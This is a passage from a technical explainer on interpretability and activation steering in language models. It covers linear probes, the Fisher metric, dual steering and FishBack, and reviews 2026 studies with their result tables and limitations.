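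The definition also needs a safeguard against overfitting. With 49 questions and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear function can almost always fit any labels exactly, even random ones. A researcher must either use many more texts than dimensions or test the probe on new texts. Engels and colleagues limited the problem by first reducing the vectors to five principal components.

Their intervention is evidence that the model uses the circle, since changing the two circle values moved the output towards the answer for the new day. But they reported an average change in logits, so judging whether the intervention passed or failed would also require a threshold for success. The study of calendar sums also shows that a model can use the circle to identify the starting day without using it for the calculation.

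### Testing against chance

Lee and colleagues describe two 2025 studies that tested the hypothesis statistically. Guo and colleagues tested whether embeddings reflect attributes such as gender, age and occupation linearly, and whether the effects of these attributes add up in new combinations. The real data fitted significantly better than data with the attributes randomly reassigned among the vectors. In two image models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, Reizinger and colleagues found that linear functions of the second-to-last layer predicted human labels, such as an object's size or position, significantly better than chance.

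Lee and colleagues point out that such a test needs a null hypothesis describing what the vectors would look like without linear representations. Researchers have not agreed on one. If the null hypothesis is that the vectors follow a normal distribution, for example, rejecting it shows only that they are not normally distributed. The tests also rely on assumptions about how the data arise that may not hold for other datasets.

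Beating chance is also weak evidence that a feature is linear. On the ideal weekday circle, a linear function explains 66% of the variance in the day's number, which would be highly significant with enough texts, even though the days do not lie along a line in that order. A non-linear probe could recover the number exactly, so comparing the two probes on new texts would reveal the curve that a test against chance misses.

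## Which geometry best predicts the effects of steering?

The causal inner product uses the same matrix for every text. Park and colleagues argued at the 2026 ICML conference that the right matrix depends on what the model is about to predict. They measure the distance between two context vectors by how much the resulting predictions differ, and derive a steering method, dual steering, from that measure. Other researchers have extended the measure to the middle layers, where people usually steer.

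### Distance as a change in predictions

The usual measure of the difference between two predictions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)], where the sum runs over all words y.

It is zero if the predictions are identical, and large if P gives substantial probability to words that Q makes very unlikely. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

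If we add a small vector δ to a context vector λ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

½ δᵀHδ, where H is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with each word weighted by its current probability.

This H is the Fisher metric at λ. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that δᵀHδ is the variance, under the current prediction, of the changes that δ makes to the logits. It is therefore zero for a vector that raises every logit equally, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

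The same steering step changes a model's output more in some texts than in others. In the four-word model, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1), a small step along (0, 1) raises the logits of the two French words. Their combined probability is 11.9% at the context vector (−1, −1) and 50% at (1, −1). The KL divergence between the output distributions before and after the step is about 2.4 times as large at (1, −1). A single inner product for the whole space cannot reproduce this difference, because it gives the step the same length at both context vectors.

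The Fisher metric also avoids the ambiguity that makes ordinary angles unreliable. If a model's coordinates change but its predictions don't, H changes along with δ, so the length of δ under the metric stays the same.

### Interpolation as AND and OR

Each context vector has a dual coordinate, the average unembedding vector under the model's prediction:

φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y).

At (−1, −1) in the four-word model, φ is (0.36, 0.12), close to "king", the most likely word. If every change to a context vector alters the prediction, λ and φ determine each other, so each describes the same prediction. A straight line in one is usually a curve in the other.

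This gives two ways to blend a pair of contexts. Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 89.9%, "Berlin" 0.1% and "the" 10%, and another swaps the probabilities of the two cities.

| Blend | Paris | Berlin | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the context vectors | 18.7% | 18.7% | 62.5% |
| Midpoint between the dual coordinates | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Averaging two context vectors averages their logits, so a word stays likely only if both contexts give it reasonable support. Park and colleagues compare this to a logical AND. Averaging the dual coordinates behaves like OR, because it keeps words that either context makes likely. Park and colleagues prove that, if the resulting prediction is called the blend, averaging context vectors minimises the average of KL(blend ‖ context) and averaging dual coordinates minimises the average of KL(context ‖ blend). In a real model, the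 blend from dual coordinates may not equal the exact mixture of the two predictions, but it is the closest prediction to that mixture that the softmax can produce.

Both patterns appeared in Gemma-3-4B, a language model from Google, and in MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. In MetaCLIP-2, the softmax runs over a set of images instead of words. Halfway between the context vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog", a picture of a black-and-white dog was much more likely than for either caption.

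### Dual steering

Suppose a researcher has a linear probe β for a binary concept W, so that the log-odds of W = 1 are β · λ plus a constant. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of β to the context vector. Since a probe is a dual vector, Park and colleagues add it to the dual coordinate instead:

φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

This rule follows from an optimisation problem. Among all context vectors λ that give the probe a chosen reading, β · λ = c, we look for the one whose prediction is closest to the original. If "closest" means the shortest ordinary distance, the answer is to add a multiple of β to λ₀. Park and colleagues minimise KL(P₀ ‖ P) instead, where P₀ is the original prediction and P the new one. By the softmax formula,

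KL(P₀ ‖ P) = A(λ) − A(λ₀) − φ(λ₀) · (λ − λ₀),

where A(λ) is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator. The gradient of A is φ, so the gradient of the whole expression with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum, this gradient must be at right angles to every direction that keeps β · λ fixed. It must therefore be a multiple of β, which is the rule for dual steering.

So far, the theorem limits the total change in the prediction, including the intended one. To separate the two, Park and colleagues assume that the prediction factorises. For a word that belongs to a pair, such as "mother", the probability must be the product of two numbers: the probability of the concept value (female) and the probability of what the pair shares (parent). Neutral words such as "friend" keep a probability of their own. The off-target distribution covers the shared meanings and the neutral words.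 Under this assumption,

total KL = m₀ × (KL for the concept) + (KL for the off-target distribution),

where m₀ is the original probability of all the paired words together. The constraint fixes the KL for the concept, and m₀ depends only on the starting point. Minimising the total therefore also minimises the off-target part.

Adding a vector directly to λ solves a similar problem with the two predictions swapped inside the KL divergence. The concept term is then multiplied by the paired words' new probability, which steering can reduce by moving probability to neutral words. Park and colleagues think this explains why ordinary steering often makes unrelated words more likely.

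The factorisation is a strong condition because it requires all pairs to have the same odds. If "mother" is three times as likely as "father", "aunt" must be three times as likely as "uncle". The earlier chess example breaks this condition because it favours "queen" but not "woman". Park and colleagues note that dual steering can still work better than ordinary steering when the condition fails, although the theorem then guarantees only the smallest total change.

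### How small is the smallest change?

Adding a comma at (2, −1) to the four-word model, as in an earlier example, satisfies both conditions exactly. Every intervention in this table starts from (−1, −1) and raises the odds of a female word over a male one from 0.14 to 7.4.

| Intervention | Added vector | English words | French words | Comma | Off-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 68.5% | 9.3% | 22.2% | 0 |
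| Keep the odds of French against English | (2, −2) | 5.3% | 0.7% | 94.0% | 1.67 |
| Inverse-covariance formula, comma included | (2, −0.29) | 20.3% | 15.2% | 64.5% | 0.55 |
| Add the probe | (2, 0) | 22.8% | 22.8% | 54.5% | 0.47 |
| Dual steering | (2, 0.26) | 24.2% | 31.5% | 44.4% | 0.45 |

Dual steering has the lowest off-target KL, as the theorem implies, but it still doubles the comma's probability and more than triples the French words' probability. Once the gender odds are fixed, a vector of two numbers leaves only one number to adjust, so no steering method can keep both the comma and the language steady. Real models have thousands of dimensions and more room to avoid such conflicts, but they also have more concepts to preserve.

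The vector (2, −2) in the table preserves the balance between French and English perfectly but has by far the highest KL. Mathematics alone can't determine which of these criteria matters more. KL measures how much probability moves, regardless of what the words mean, so replacing "big" with "large" can raise it as much as replacing "safe" with "unsafe".

The dual path is curved. It leaves (−1, −1) in the direction (1, 0.79), towards French, and arrives in the direction (1, −0.35). A researcher who calculated the direction once and kept following it would miss the best endpoint.

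### How the causal inner product fits in

For a small step Δ, the change in the dual coordinate is approximately HΔ. Dual steering sets this change to εβ, with a small number ε, so

Δ = ε H⁻¹β.

The earlier formula for steering with the causal inner product was Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄(W), where Cov(γ) weights every word in the vocabulary equally. The unembedding direction γ̄(W) measures the log-odds within each pair, so it can be used as the probe β. At the context vector λ = 0, all logits are zero and all words are equally likely, so H equals Cov(γ). The causal inner product therefore gives the direction of the first small step of dual steering from λ = 0. This follows from the two formulas, though Park and colleagues do not draw the connection in the 2026 paper.

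In the original four-word model, the two methods agree at every context vector because the model's predictions about gender and language are always independent and H⁻¹β always points along (1, −1). The methods disagree once the comma is added, because its effect on H depends on its probability.

With a real vocabulary, the equal-weight formula lets tens of thousands of implausible tokens determine the steering vector, while the Fisher metric mostly reflects the few tokens that could plausibly come next. But the equal-weight formula gives one vector that can be reused for any text, whereas dual steering requires computing a new matrix for each text and again after each step.

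### Tests on Gemma and MetaCLIP

Applying the theorem to a real model raises two practical problems. First, a dual coordinate is an average of unembedding vectors, so it must lie within the region those vectors enclose, but adding tβ may give a point outside that region. Second, if the model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", H contains almost no variation between male and female words, so inverting it fails.

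Park and colleagues therefore take small steps and add 0.005 to each diagonal entry of H before solving for the direction. When the prediction is too concentrated, the added term first spreads probability over more words, and the path then turns towards the intended direction. Like the earlier ridge term, the added term makes the result depend on the model's coordinates again.

For Gemma, they collected context vectors from the first 256 tokens of 10,000 web texts. They built over 300 word pairs for verb changes, such as "maintain" to "maintains", and for changes from English to French. They kept only positions where the three most likely tokens all belonged to one side of a concept's pairs and had a combined probability of at least 70%. Each probe was the difference between the two sides' average context vectors or average dual coordinates. The baseline added the same probe to the context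 vector, and both methods continued until the concept's probability reached 99.99%.

Park and colleagues then compared the off-target effects at equal concept probabilities, using three measures:

- the total probability of the paired words, which should stay constant;
- the KL divergence between the old and new off-target distributions;
- the change in the ranking of the off-target items.

The results are reported as curves, without summary statistics. Dual steering did better on all three measures for English⇒French in Gemma, and for yellow⇒green shapes and carrot⇒broccoli photographs in MetaCLIP-2. Its advantage was largest partway through the change. In a sentence that ends "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", ordinary steering towards third-person verbs moved a lot of probability to "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".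 With the caption "a photo of one cat", ordinary steering towards "dog" temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog the top result.

Ordinary steering also kept the off-target KL low for several concepts when the probe was the difference between average context vectors, although the ranking of the off-target items could still shift considerably. So part of the benefit depends on which probe the baseline uses.

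The probes also did not exactly meet the theorem's assumption. At the same probe reading, contexts on the dual steering path usually had a lower probability of the target concept than natural contexts did. The only baseline was adding the probe, so the tests do not show whether dual steering improves on the causal inner product. They cover only the last layer and positions where one of the paired words was already the obvious next word.

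### Carrying the metric back to the middle layers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extended the Fisher metric to the residual stream in earlier layers. Let h be the vector there, and let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how each coordinate of the context vector responds to a small change in h. Adding δ to h changes the context vector by about Jδ. Substituting this into the cost at the last layer gives

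½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

The probe has to move back too. Adding δ changes its reading by β · Jδ, which equals q · δ with q = Jᵀβ. To change the reading by ρ at the lowest cost, Gδ must be a multiple of q, and therefore

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q).

At the last layer, J is the identity matrix and this becomes H⁻¹β, the small dual step. If G is the identity, the formula gives q, the direction of a flat geometry. (G is usually close to singular, so the method also adds a small number to its diagonal.)

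In GPT-2 Small, the geometry is far from Euclidean. At each of the four layers tested, even the best multiple of the identity matrix approximated G with a relative error above 97%. By one measure of effective dimension, the model's predictions were sensitive to only 2% to 17% of the 768 dimensions.

Wang and colleagues compared FishBack with five existing steering methods on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each method steered the same texts until the concept had a probability of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and a comparison counted only if both methods reached the target. The results table gives the median ratio of the other method's off-target KL to FishBack's, and the share of cases in which FishBack's was lower. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the table covers only the early and middle layers.

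| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (difference of averages) | 1.42 (68.7%) | 2.22 (69.0%) | 1.77 (71.3%) |
| ActAdd (difference between two prompts) | 6.52 (93.9%) | 3.50 (84.5%) | 2.93 (85.0%) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80.1%) | 3.08 (77.9%) | 3.61 (87.6%) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87.2%) | 2.20 (71.1%) | 1.93 (70.3%) |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81.0%) | 2.75 (76.6%) | 2.11 (74.5%) |
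| FishBack's procedure with a flat metric | 1.30 (80.1%) | 1.79 (70.3%) | 2.45 (86.7%) |
| The best of the five methods in each case | 1.25 (63.5%) | 1.64 (64.3%) | 1.49 (66.9%) |

FishBack's median reductions relative to the five other methods range from 1.4-fold to 6.5-fold on GPT-2 Small and from 1.8-fold to 3.6-fold on the larger models. The comparison with a flat metric isolates the contribution of the geometry, which is only a 1.3-fold gain on GPT-2 Small. FishBack also does worse than the other methods in a substantial minority of cases, including about a third of its comparisons with the best of them.

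The advantage nearly disappeared in the deepest layers tested on the larger models. Only one of 18 comparisons was statistically significant at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B, and two of 18 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a flatter metric at those depths. GPT-2 Small showed the opposite pattern, with 10 of 16 comparisons significant at layer 3 and all 18 at layer 11, so depth alone does not predict where the correction helps.

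Using the last-layer metric H at earlier layers without transforming it gave an off-target KL 1.35 to 2.72 times as high as FishBack's on GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times as high on Qwen3-8B. A geometry that suits the last layer therefore can't simply be reused at earlier ones. On Llama-3-8B, too few cases reached all the targets to draw a conclusion.

### What FishBack's test leaves out

All three concepts are verb inflections, changing "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". Wang and colleagues argue that three are enough because the optimality proof covers every concept. But the proof assumes small steps and a probe that measures the concept correctly. Ordinary steering vectors are unreliable, which gives reason to doubt that such a probe exists for honesty or flattery.

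The tested method also differs from the formula. Each step combines the raw probe direction q with the part of the Fisher direction perpendicular to q, both scaled to length 1. The weights are 0.5 for q and about 0.87 for the other part on the larger models, and 0.3 and about 0.95 on GPT-2 Small. This combination still shifts the concept when G is hard to invert, but it is no longer the smallest step as measured by G. Even so, FishBack reached only 68% to 75% of its targets on Qwen3-8B, compared with 23% to 36% for the flat version.

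A more serious gap in Wang and colleagues' measure of off-target change is that it misses any probability that moves from the paired words to the neutral ones, because it only compares the neutral words' relative probabilities before and after steering. That movement is the leakage that Park and colleagues set out to prevent. Wang and colleagues chose test contexts in which three paired words had a combined probability of at least 70%, so the measure covers at most 30% of the original probability. This contradicts their defense of the measure, which is that paired words have little probability in those contexts.

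Other methods learn the geometry from recorded activations instead of calculating it from the model. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) fit a curved surface to the activations and steer along it, and Raval and colleagues (2026) use a related technique. Wang and colleagues point out that these methods don't guarantee an optimal path. But unlike the Fisher metric, they account for whether a steered vector still resembles one the model would produce by itself.

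### How far the prediction holds

A metric that predicts the effects of steering should predict the size of the side effects. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested this on 11 models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For very small steps, the measured KL divergence matched ½ δᵀGδ, with a median ratio of 1.000 and a range from 0.948 to 1.224. Calculus guarantees this match for small enough steps, so the result mainly confirms that the computation is correct.

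The more informative test used larger steps. Before each intervention, Picozzi calculated the Fisher step's predicted advantage, meaning how many times as much a flat-metric step with the same effect on the target would change the output. Over 3,515 measurements, the median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967. The average ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.86 and then 0.76 as the steps grew, so the predictions were still roughly correct at those sizes but increasingly overstated the advantage.

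When Picozzi recalculated both directions after every step, the flat-metric paths accumulated 11 to 127 times as much KL as the Fisher paths. Wang and colleagues found a ratio of only 1.3 to 2.5 against a flat metric, but the two ratios measure different things. Picozzi added up the entire change between successive predictions, the quantity that each Fisher step minimises. Wang and colleagues counted only changes among neutral words and mixed the raw probe into each step.

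Recomputing the metric for every text is a practical drawback, and Picozzi also tested a reusable version. He learned one steering vector from four prompts, using a metric averaged over four reference prompts, and applied it to eight new prompts. In four models, the vector shifted the average preference for true answers, or against flattering ones, in the intended direction. It disturbed the continuations of the reference prompts about 3 to 6 times less than a flat-metric vector did. Because the metric was computed from those same reference prompts, this result does not show how much the vector would disturb unrelated text.

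### From the next word to a whole response

The theory so far bounds the change in one prediction. When a model writes a response, each steered word becomes part of the text that determines the next prediction, so small changes can build up. Entesari and colleagues proved that the Fisher cost, summed over positions, gives the right gradient for the whole response when the steering vectors are small, but their proof does not cover large interventions.

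Their method learns a separate last-layer steering vector for each position in a response. It increases the score from a reward model, a program that rates responses, while a penalty based on the Fisher metric limits how much the predictions change. They compared several penalties on 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The table shows the best reward found, the total length of the steering vectors, and the KL divergence summed over positions.

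| Method | Reward | Length of vectors | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | none | none |

The Fisher penalty shortened the vectors by 28% compared with no penalty. If the KL grows with the square of length, shortening alone would reduce it by about half, but it fell by 71%. This suggests that the penalty also found less disruptive directions. The length penalty reduced the KL much further, but its reward was below that of the unsteered responses. Since Entesari and colleagues did not compare the penalties at equal rewards, the table can't show which offers the better trade-off.

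In wider tests on four models of up to 14 billion parameters, the method had the highest average reward in six of seven settings, including a tie with the best unsteered response in one. For open-ended responses, however, the same reward model guided the steering and scored the results, so the higher scores may partly reflect its errors. The KL figures come from text that the unsteered model wrote, so they exclude the further changes that arise once the model continues from its own steered text.
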